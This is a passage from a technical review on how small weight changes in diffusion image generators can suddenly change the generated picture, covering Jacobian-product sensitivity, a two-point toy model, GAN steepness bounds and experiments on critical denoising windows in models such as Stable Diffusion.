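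Here g_s is the direct effect of the weight change on step s, with the incoming state held fixed. J_s is the step's Jacobian, a matrix that converts a small change in the state entering the step into the resulting change in the state leaving it. The seed does not depend on b, so d_0 is zero. Substituting each equation into the next gives

d_T = g_T + J_T g_(T−1) + J_T J_(T−1) g_(T−2) + … + J_T J_(T−1) ⋯ J_2 g_1

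Each step contributes one term, and every later step stretches or shrinks it. In a 28-step sampler, the first step's contribution is multiplied by 27 Jacobians. If each one stretches it by 20 percent, it grows 137-fold. If four of them triple it and the rest leave its size unchanged, it grows 81-fold. If each shrinks it by 10 percent, only 6 percent remains. The effect also depends on the contribution's direction, because a Jacobian can stretch one direction while shrinking thousands of others.

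*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2025) uses the continuous-time version of this formula to predict how the picture from a fixed seed changes when the training data change. In small image models, the median correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.46 for faces and 0.31 for handwritten digits after retraining with 10 percent new data, and 0.66 and 0.51 after fine-tuning on the new data alone. The formula gives only the slope at the starting weights, so it cannot predict whether the picture will change more sharply as the weights move further.

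Fine-tuning research shows that the product of Jacobians can grow or shrink. To train a generator on a score for its finished pictures, researchers pass gradients back through the same chain of steps. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion, the gradient grows sharply with the number of steps it passes through. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reduced the problem by blocking the gradient through the network's input, which removes the network's part of each Jacobian. But *EasyTune* (2026) reports that similar products shrink rapidly towards zero in a diffusion model that generates human motion.

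### A generator with two possible pictures

The smallest useful example has two training "pictures", the numbers −1 and +1, in equal proportions. They could stand for a dog facing left and a dog facing right. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses the same data to sketch the paths that samplers follow.

Let x be the current noisy value and σ the noise level. The two possible originals have likelihoods proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²), so the odds of +1 against −1 are e^(2x/σ²). The ideal denoiser returns the average of the two originals, weighted by their probabilities:

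D(x) = P(+1) − P(−1) = tanh(x/σ²)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1 and is 0 at 0. A single artificial neuron can compute this denoiser, with x/σ² as its input and a bias of zero. Now change the bias to b:

D(x) = tanh(x/σ² + b)

The odds of +1 are now e^(2b) times as high at every noise level. That is exactly how the ideal denoiser would behave if +1 were e^(2b) times as common as −1 in the training data. The share of seeds that end at +1 is therefore

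p = 1/(1 + e^(−2b))

Across the population, the share rises gradually from 50 percent at b = 0 to about 55 percent at b = 0.1, 73 percent at b = 0.5 and 88 percent at b = 1.

Individual seeds behave differently. A deterministic sampler with very many steps follows the equation

dx/dσ = (x − D(x))/σ

from a high noise level down to zero. Two paths can't cross, because the value at any noise level fixes the whole path in both directions, so two paths that met would have to be the same path. The seeds therefore stay in order. Cont (2026), in *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations*, proves a more precise statement: in one dimension, the share of the population below a given path never changes. *On the Convergence and Straightness of Rectified Flow* (2024) proves the same ordering for models that use straight-line mixtures of image and noise, as FLUX.1 does.

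The lowest seeds, a share 1 − p of the total, end at −1 and the rest end at +1. If a seed lies u standard deviations from the centre of the starting noise, a share Φ(u) of all seeds lies below it, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The seed flips when Φ(u) = 1 − p, which gives

b = ½ ln[(1 − Φ(u))/Φ(u)]

| Seed, in standard deviations | Seeds below it | Flips from −1 to +1 at b = | Share of +1 at that point |
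|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 48.0% | 0.04 | 52.0% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 0.20 | 59.9% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 0.40 | 69.1% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.83 | 84.1% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 1.88 | 97.7% |

Raising b from 0 to 0.1 flips the 5 percent of seeds that lie between −0.125 and 0 standard deviations. Each of those pictures changes completely, and the other 95 percent end exactly where they did before. Someone who watched the seed at −0.05 would report a sudden change near b = 0.04, while someone who watched the seed at −1 would see nothing until b reached about 0.83. (The formula assumes that the starting noise is much larger than the distance between the two pictures. With Karras and colleagues' starting level of 80, the thresholds in the table move by less than 0.02.)

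### Where the slope becomes steep

A rough sampler with only five steps is enough to show the sensitivity formula at work. In a step from noise level σ to a lower level rσ, the new value is a mixture of the old value and the denoiser's output:

new x = rx + (1 − r)D(x)

The slope of tanh is 1 − D², so the two quantities in the sensitivity formula are

J = r + (1 − r)(1 − D²)/σ² and g = (1 − r)(1 − D²)

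When b = 0, a seed at exactly 0 stays on the border between the two basins, so D is 0 at every step.

| Noise level | Direct effect g | Stretch J | Product of later stretches | Contribution to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.25 to 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

The slopes add up to 61.5. The weight change has a modest direct effect at every step, but the last two steps multiply the earlier changes by 40, so 85 percent of the total comes from the first three steps. As b rises from −0.024 to 0.024, the output goes from about −0.9 to 0.9.

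For a seed one standard deviation above the centre, the same sum is less than 10⁻¹². By the last steps D is almost exactly 1, so 1 − D² is almost zero and the network's output no longer responds to b. With the same weights, the picture from one seed can therefore be extremely sensitive to a perturbation that barely affects the picture from another.

A more accurate sampler makes the slope much steeper. Suppose it follows the equation exactly and stops at a noise level of 0.1. The seed at −0.05 then goes from −0.5 to +0.5 while b increases by about 0.0000006. Many generators store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values near 0.04 are about 0.00024 apart, so probably no value of b stored in that format would give an intermediate picture. The test proposed earlier, which repeatedly halves the step in strength, would then show a jump even though the function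 is continuous.

Real pictures of one kind differ from one another, and this spread limits the stretching. Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, replaces the two points with bell-shaped clusters centred at −a and +a, each with standard deviation σ₀. For a path along the border, small differences grow by a factor of

exp(½[a²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(a²/σ₀²)])

This is about 18 when a is three times σ₀ and about 33,000 when a is five times σ₀. The switch between two kinds of picture should be more abrupt when the difference between them is larger relative to the variety within each kind.

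### GANs, random samplers and many dimensions

A GAN has only one pass, so no chain of denoising steps can amplify a weight change. The same formula still applies inside the pass, with layers in place of steps. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that a one-pass generator must be steep if it is to produce two separate clusters. For two equally common clusters of standard deviation σ₀ whose centres are a distance ℓ apart, the largest ratio of output change to seed change must be at least

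σ₀ exp(ℓ²/8σ₀²)

With centres at −1 and +1 and σ₀ = 0.25, the minimum steepness is about 745. If the gap between the clusters is complete, no finite steepness is enough. A GAN below the minimum has to turn some seeds into pictures that lie between the clusters. A gradual weight change could then take a seed's picture through strange hybrids, whereas a diffusion model would switch quickly. The theorem concerns changes to the seed, but changing some weights, such as the first layer's bias, can have the same effect as moving the seed. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models could fit separate clusters with a much less steep network, because the sampler applies the network many times.

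For a sampler that adds fresh noise, the result depends on whether the experimenter reuses that noise. If the later noise is the same in every run, the picture is still a fixed function of the weights, and Scarvelis and Solomon show that the same sensitivity equation holds. If the noise is new each time, a starting point has only a probability of ending at +1. In the two-point example, with a sampler that exactly reverses the noising process, that probability is

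1/(1 + e^(−2(x/σ² + b)))

At a starting noise level of 80, the seed at −0.05 standard deviations has x = −4, so x/σ² is only −0.0006. The starting noise then barely affects the outcome, and the probability rises smoothly with b. According to Karras and colleagues, fresh noise also corrects errors from earlier steps, because it moves the state towards the right distribution for its noise level.

The two-point example applies exactly to two real pictures, however many numbers each contains. If the pictures are the vectors μ and −μ, the ideal denoiser is μ tanh(μ·x/σ²), and only the part of the seed that lies along μ affects which picture appears. A FLUX.1 latent has about 262,000 numbers, but with only two such pictures, a single weighted sum of those numbers would determine which one appears. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*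 (2026) starts from this two-picture case.

With more than two pictures, the seeds have no natural order. Paths can go around one another, and a seed can cross several borders as b increases or return to a basin it has left. For equally common clusters of the same shape, Sarkar shows that the borders at low noise are flat surfaces halfway between neighbouring centres. A weight change alters the kind of picture a seed produces only if it pushes the state across one of these surfaces, so a large push parallel to a border might not change it.

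For one family of high-dimensional systems, unrelated to image generation, *The tentacles landscape* (2026) proves that a random starting point is close to the borders of many basins at once. If image generators were similar, many seeds would lie near a border, and a small weight change could flip a large share of them. Cont's results suggest otherwise, at least for very small errors. For the equation behind diffusion sampling, he proves that as the network's error shrinks to zero, so does the volume of starting points whose paths end up far from the correct ones. The guarantee applies to the volume, not to any particular seed, and it improves only logarithmically as the error falls. He proves it for the equation run in the direction that adds noise, and extending it to the reverse direction requires stronger assumptions.

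### Four kinds of sudden change

Researchers use words such as "collapse", "switch" and "threshold" for at least four different events, only one of which is the border crossing in the two-point example.

When a seed crosses a border, its picture usually looks good both before and after, but shows something different. Different seeds cross at different strengths, so statistics over many seeds change gradually. Many seeds can also change together when a whole basin appears or vanishes. Hess and Morris (2025), in *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit*, study systems that move downhill on a landscape with very little noise. As one parameter varies, the arrangement of basins in these systems typically changes only at isolated values. A real sampler is more complicated because its landscape changes with the noise level.

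Compounding errors ruin the picture instead of replacing it with a different one. Suppose each of 28 steps multiplies the existing error by a and adds an error of size 1. The final error is 9.5 if a is 0.9, 28 if a is 1, 134 if a is 1.1 and 819 if a is 1.2. So a perturbation that gradually raises a as it gets stronger can have little effect at first, then spoil the pictures from nearly every seed within a narrow range of strengths. A perturbation could plausibly raise a because a network that receives states unlike those in its training data will probably make larger errors.

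Removing a part that carried a large signal is sudden for a simpler reason. The experiment removes the whole part at once, so the next layer's input immediately changes by a large amount, as in the invented layer described near the start. Later steps don't have to amplify the change. The massive activations are the clearest real example.

The last kind of sudden change comes from the measurement. Measuring at widely spaced points can make a gradual change look abrupt, so Fraser's five strengths were too few to establish a jump between faces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in general how a threshold can have the same effect, when a test records only whether a smoothly changing score exceeds it. For example, if an SSCD similarity above 0.7 counts as a copy, a steady fall from 0.75 to 0.65 looks like a sudden end to copying.

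Research on language models shows that a smooth measure doesn't always remove the suddenness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported leaps in ability but not all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models that differed only in their random starting point and found that their scores formed two separate clusters, even on a continuous scale. Larger models are more likely to land in the successful cluster. In the two-point example, too, each case goes one way or the other and only the proportions change gradually, but the randomness comes from the picture's seed rather than from training.

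A few tests can separate the four kinds in an image generator:

| Cause | Which seeds change | Pictures afterwards | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a border | Different seeds at different strengths | Good, but of another kind | Plot each seed separately in fine steps, and plot the share of each kind over many seeds |
| Compounding errors | Nearly all, at similar strengths | Poor | Apply the perturbation at fewer denoising steps and see whether the failure moves to a higher strength |
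| Loss of a strong signal | Nearly all, once the part is gone | Often poor | Scale the part down gradually, and remove other parts of equal size |
| Coarse grid or pass mark | No special group | Little different on either side of the pass mark, or at neighbouring strengths on a finer grid | Add strengths in between and plot the underlying score |

It makes sense to check the measurement first, because this takes little work and a false jump needs no further explanation. The next step is to plot individual seeds. If they fail together, applying the perturbation at only some steps and scaling down single parts can help distinguish compounding errors from a lost signal. The causes can also combine. For instance, losing a strong signal at an early step could push some seeds across a border and cause errors to build up in others.

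A similar test could help explain the sudden failure of Stable Diffusion 2's heavily pruned text encoder. The pictures ended as plain noise, so border crossings between good pictures can't explain it. That leaves the two explanations discussed earlier, many small errors or the loss of a few critical weights. Restoring random halves of the last weights removed would help decide between them. Any half should give a similar partial repair if the damage came from many small errors, but if a few weights were critical, some halves should repair the pictures almost completely and others hardly at all.

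## Moments in denoising when a small disturbance decides the image

In most tests, disturbing a partly denoised image changes the final picture most in the first part of denoising and hardly at all in the last steps. Several theories predict narrow windows during denoising when a diffusion model settles one feature of the picture, such as its subject or background. Experiments support this prediction in small models and, less firmly, in Stable Diffusion. Most of these experiments disturb the partly denoised image, not the weights, so they test only part of the explanation for why changing the weights can suddenly change the picture.

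### When two possible pictures separate

Physicists speak of spontaneous symmetry breaking when a balanced state becomes unstable and a tiny push sends the system to one of several equally good alternatives. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to the two-point example, using a sampler that adds fresh noise. They multiply the original by θ, which grows from 0 to 1 during generation, and add noise of variance 1 − θ². The sampler pulls a value near 0 back towards 0 until θ reaches

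θ_c = √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64

After that, it pushes the value away, towards one of two new resting points, which reach −1 and +1 by the end. This change happens at a noise level σ of about 1.2 in the earlier notation.

Only noise added near the critical point grows and decides the picture. Noise added well before or well after it should fade, because the sampler pulls the value back to the centre beforehand and to the nearer resting point afterwards.

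The claim about early noise depends on the sampler. With a deterministic sampler, the same calculation gives a push away from 0 at a rate proportional to θ⁴/(1 − θ²)², which is tiny at first but never negative, so an early displacement persists and grows later. This fits the five-step example, where most of the final slope came from the early steps. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect early disturbances to fade in FLUX.1, which people usually run deterministically.

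Raya and Ambrogioni tested the theory on five sets of small pictures, including handwritten digits and faces. They skipped the early denoising steps and started from pure noise at a later step. As they moved the starting point later, FID stayed roughly constant, and sometimes improved, until a threshold, after which it worsened sharply. They also tried starting late from noise with the same mean and covariance as noised training pictures. For 64-pixel faces and five denoising steps with fresh noise, this improved FID from 48.4 to 31.2. A simple bell-curve distribution can apparently replace most of what the early steps do. But FID doesn't measure when an individual picture becomes sensitive to a disturbance.

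For a more direct check, they computed the energy landscape implied by the network along curves between pairs of generated pictures. The landscape had one valley early in denoising and two later. The valley split well after the threshold in the FID test, which suggests that real pictures have several critical moments, with individual pictures separating later than broad groups.

### Predicting the time of the split

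Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, give a formula for the time when a picture commits to a broad class. In their model, time t measures how much noise the picture contains: the original is multiplied by e^(−t), and generation runs from large t down to 0. Commitment, which they call speciation, occurs at about

t_S = ½ ln Λ

Here Λ is the variance of the training pictures along the direction in which they differ most. At time t the original pictures contribute a variance of Λe^(−2t) along that direction, and the noise contributes about 1. The two are equal at t_S. At larger t, noise hides the difference between the classes.

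The theory also predicts a later "collapse", when the path heads for one training picture, if the network has learned the training set exactly. Real networks learn a smoother function, which usually prevents collapse when there is enough training data.

To test the first formula, Biroli and colleagues trained models on pairs of classes, such as pandas and seashores. They stopped generation at time t, copied the state, and finished both copies with independent noise. Copies made early in generation ended in the same class half the time, as expected by chance, while copies made late almost always did.

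| Training pictures | Numbers per picture | Λ | Predicted t_S | Strength of the original at t_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 24% |
| ImageNet, 16 pixels wide | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 57% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 29% |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 13% |

Dividing time by the predicted t_S made the five curves look very similar. This is good evidence for the formula, since the pictures differ so much, but weaker evidence for a narrow window. In the two-cluster model behind the theory, t_S grows as ½ ln d, where d is the number of values in a picture, while the width of the transition stays at about 1. For a FLUX.1 latent, ½ ln d is only about 6.2, so the transition would still take up a noticeable part of denoising.

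The copying test also needs fresh noise, because with a deterministic sampler both copies would give the same picture. For such a sampler, a window is instead a period when an outside disturbance can still change the outcome.

Later papers extend the theory to other kinds of diffusion model. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same three regimes in models of discrete data, and the speciation time it predicts matches the point where paths separate. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that linking two kinds of data splits speciation into transitions at separate times.

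### Coarse features before fine ones

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, explain why different features should have different windows. They take a finished picture, add noise for a time t, denoise it again, and ask which features survive. Their proof covers data made of separate clusters, each with a single peak. To keep a feature but lose finer details, t has to be long enough to blur together the clusters that share the feature, and short enough to keep them apart from the rest. For bell-shaped clusters of standard deviation 1, the main terms in these two limits are

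ln(largest distance within the group) and ln(smallest distance to a cluster outside it)

One of their examples has clusters centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. For the two on the left, the main terms are ln 200 ≈ 5.3, from the distance between them, and ln 29,800 ≈ 10.3, from the gap between the left and right sides. If a point is noised for a short time and then denoised, it returns to its own cluster. After a medium time it may land in either cluster on its own side, and after a long time it may land in any of the four. Denoising reverses this order, so it determines the side first and then the cluster.

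Li and Chen looked for this order in 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 500 denoising steps. When they increased the noising from 480 to 490 steps, the share of pictures that kept their background dropped by 25 percent. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15 percent between 470 and 490. Colour changed less sharply, between 450 and 470. The model therefore seems to settle background and size before colour. In 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, with 100 steps, agreement on gender fell from over 80 percent to about 50 percent between steps 80 and 84. However, CLIP assigned all the labels by choosing between two or three descriptions, which can make a gradual change look more abrupt.

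Other papers also find that coarse structure forms before fine detail, but they don't establish narrow windows. *From Competition to Synergy* (2025) separated intermediate pictures into coarse and fine patterns and found that the coarse ones dominate the early steps. In an example from *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was given a noised picture and a new caption. At noise levels between 0.73 and 0.93, where 1 is pure noise, it followed the caption and kept the original structure. At 0.96 it replaced the picture. *Scale Your Instructions* (2025) replaced a generator's text and image inputs with blank ones partway through denoising and found that doing so after step 20 of 50 had little effect.

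### Two equally close pictures

As in the two-point example, an ideal network's prediction is a weighted average of the training pictures. In flow models, the velocity therefore points towards the average training picture at the start and towards a single training picture at the end, as *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (Gagneux, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes. The weights in the average have to become uneven somewhere in between.

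Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, study what happens when two possible pictures are equally close to the current state. (A projection caustic is the set of points with more than one nearest possible picture.) Let S₁ and S₂ be the squared distances from the state to the two candidates. Near the caustic, the denoising direction is approximately

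w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, with w₁ = 1/(1 + e^((S₁ − S₂)/2σ² − ln(B₁/B₂))) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

V₁ and V₂ are the pulls towards the two candidates. B₁ and B₂ measure how common pictures similar to each candidate are, with a correction for the local shape of the data. The weights are a softmax, the function that transformers use to divide a token's attention among other tokens.

The balance changes more sharply when the noise level σ is lower. If B₁ and B₂ are equal, w₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as S₁ − S₂ rises from −4.4σ² to 4.4σ². In the two-point example, S₁ − S₂ is −4x when the first candidate is +1, so this fall happens as x goes from 1.1σ² to −1.1σ². That interval is 2.2 wide at σ = 1 but only 0.022 wide at σ = 0.1. A small push to a state inside it can change which candidate has more influence.

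The formula is exact only in the limit of low noise, and it describes ideal denoising, not a trained network. Gagneux and colleagues found that trained flow models have an important intermediate stage that the formula does not show, so the layer in a real generator may be wider or in a different place.

### A detector for sensitive states

Nobody can list all the possible pictures of a large generator, so Sakamoto and Sakamoto look for the layer indirectly. If v(x) is the network's update at state x, then u(x) = v(x)/‖v(x)‖ is its direction. Their detector measures how fast the direction turns as the state changes. The cheapest version compares two nearby states:

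‖u(x + hz) − u(x − hz)‖ / 2h

where z is a random direction and h is a small distance. If the two states give almost the same direction, the result is near 0.

The plain detector mostly reacts late in denoising, when the layer is thin. To get an earlier warning, Sakamoto and Sakamoto run the detector twice on the same state, first giving the network the correct noise level and then a level near zero. They divide the second result by the first. This ratio is high when the direction is steady at the current noise level but would turn quickly at a low one. The image tests below mostly use this ratio or a similar one.

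Sakamoto and Sakamoto checked the geometry directly in two dimensions. They trained a small model on points along a curve with a sharp corner and followed 1,500 paths, each to one of the curve's two branches. They marked the region where the branches compete, and 47 percent of the paths committed to a branch while inside it. But 56 percent of all recorded states lay in that region, so commitment was no more common there than elsewhere. Most of the other paths committed close to a visit to the region, with a median gap of one step. They computed the region for a single noise level, which could make it match the commitment points less closely.

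The next test used data on two crossing lines, one horizontal and one vertical. The experimenters nudged the state towards the vertical line, either at every step or only near the places the detector flagged.

| Nudging | Average steps nudged, out of 200 | Points ending on the vertical line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.3% |
| Only near flagged places | 65.5 | 86.4% |
| At every step | 200 | 96.4% |

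Selective nudging raised the share of points that ended on the vertical line by 34 percentage points, and constant nudging raised it by 44. Selective nudging therefore recovered about 77 percent of the effect with a third of the steps. The paper puts this at 86 percent, but that is the total share of points that ended on the line, and more than half would have ended there without nudging. Without a comparison that nudged for 65 steps at other times, it's unclear how much of the effect came from the detector.

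### Tests on image models

In a test on a small CIFAR-10 model, the effect of steering depended on when Sakamoto and Sakamoto applied it. They used an image classifier to steer 25 runs towards aeroplanes. Without steering, one run produced an aeroplane. Steering at all 250 steps produced 25 aeroplanes, and steering at only ten steps in a flagged band produced 24. Steering at 11 steps in another band produced one.

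It is less clear that the model chooses its subject in the flagged band. The bands appear to refer to the model's 1,000 noise levels. If so, the successful band, 30 to 70, comes when the picture is nearly clean, and the unsuccessful band, 180 to 220, comes earlier. A classifier can recognise objects more easily in a nearly clean picture, which alone might explain the difference.

Adding random noise to the same model's state gave almost the opposite timing. In one run, noise in the first 15 recorded states changed the final picture by an average LPIPS of 0.165, compared with 0.005 for the last ten. Across five runs, the detector's signal correlated with the amount of change at 0.93 on average. But the effect of noise declined over most of the process, so the step number alone might have predicted the amount of change nearly as well, a comparison Sakamoto and Sakamoto do not report.

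They then tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with six prompts, including a house that looks like a ship and a jellyfish that resembles a chandelier. For each run, they added noise of the same total energy either in the window where the signal peaked or in a randomly chosen window elsewhere. Noise in the peak window changed the picture more for all six prompts, by a margin larger than the variation between seeds. The paper gives no figures for this test, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Part of the advantage may come from adding the noise earlier, because a random window will often fall late in denoising, when noise has little effect.

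The other results for this model are mixed. In 30 runs with the same prompts, windows with a lower detector ratio tended to be more sensitive. The rank correlation between the ratio and the change in pixels averaged −0.89. For LPIPS it averaged −0.58, and for a mountain shaped like a lion it was +0.42, the wrong sign. Which end of denoising appears more sensitive can also depend on the measure. In another run, noise in the first two steps mainly rearranged the scene, while noise in two late steps altered its appearance. The early noise changed the pixels about five times as much (a distance of 208 against 40), but LPIPS was slightly higher for the late noise (0.196 against 0.187).

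The example pictures for a prompt about a shiba inu and a volcano show something like a switch in style. Noise in any window during the first 11 or so steps made the result look like a cartoon. From about step 12 to step 15, the result changed to a cinematic look, and later noise had little effect. The dog stayed in front of the mountain throughout. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that a model can settle a picture's style after its layout.

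Changing the prompt partway through gave a similar result. The prompt first described a golden retriever in a meadow, then switched to a volcanic eruption at a time chosen from the detector's profile. The model kept the dog and added lava. With the prompts reversed, it kept the volcano and added dog-like features.

### From disturbed states to disturbed weights

These experiments measure only one of the two quantities that determine how a weight change affects the picture. Disturbing the state after step s tests how much the later steps amplify a change, which is the product J_T ⋯ J_(s+1) in the sensitivity formula. It does not measure g_s, the weight change's direct effect at step s. A step could be very sensitive to disturbances and still contribute little if the weight change hardly affects the network's prediction at that step.

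Random noise and weight changes also differ in the direction they push the latent. Suppose one direction in a latent of 262,000 numbers decides between two pictures. Random noise typically has only about 1/500 of its length along that direction. A weight change could line up with it much better and push the same way at every step. Random noise may therefore leave a picture unchanged in a window where a much smaller disturbance from a weight change would flip it.

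A weight change can also move the switching layer, which adding noise to the state cannot do. In the two-point example, adding b to the network's bias moves the balance point from x = 0 to x = −bσ², so a state can end up on the other side of it without moving.

In the weight test by Feng and colleagues, early noise reshaped objects and late noise mostly affected surfaces. This fits the general timing, but the test compares only broad periods. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) reports a more precise test on an internal signal. At each step, its model predicts features of the finished picture and uses them as an extra input. The experimenters kept the seed fixed and added noise to those features at one of 50 steps. Noise at step 10 changed the picture most. The model partly corrected noise added at earlier steps, because it makes a new prediction at every step. Noise at step 35 left the picture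 unchanged.

A sensitive window would produce this pattern, but the changes were small. Even at step 10, the reported similarity of 26.8 decibels means a typical pixel error of about 5 percent of the full brightness range. Most pictures probably kept their subject and layout, so the test shows when the internal signal matters most but not whether disturbing it makes a picture change abruptly.

A direct test would switch on one small weight change for two or three steps at a time, move that window through all of denoising, and repeat for hundreds of seeds. For each window, it would also measure g_s, the change in the network's prediction on an undisturbed state caused by the weight change. If the later steps cause the jumps, seeds should flip mainly in windows where a state disturbance in the direction of g_s is strongly amplified, even when g_s is small.
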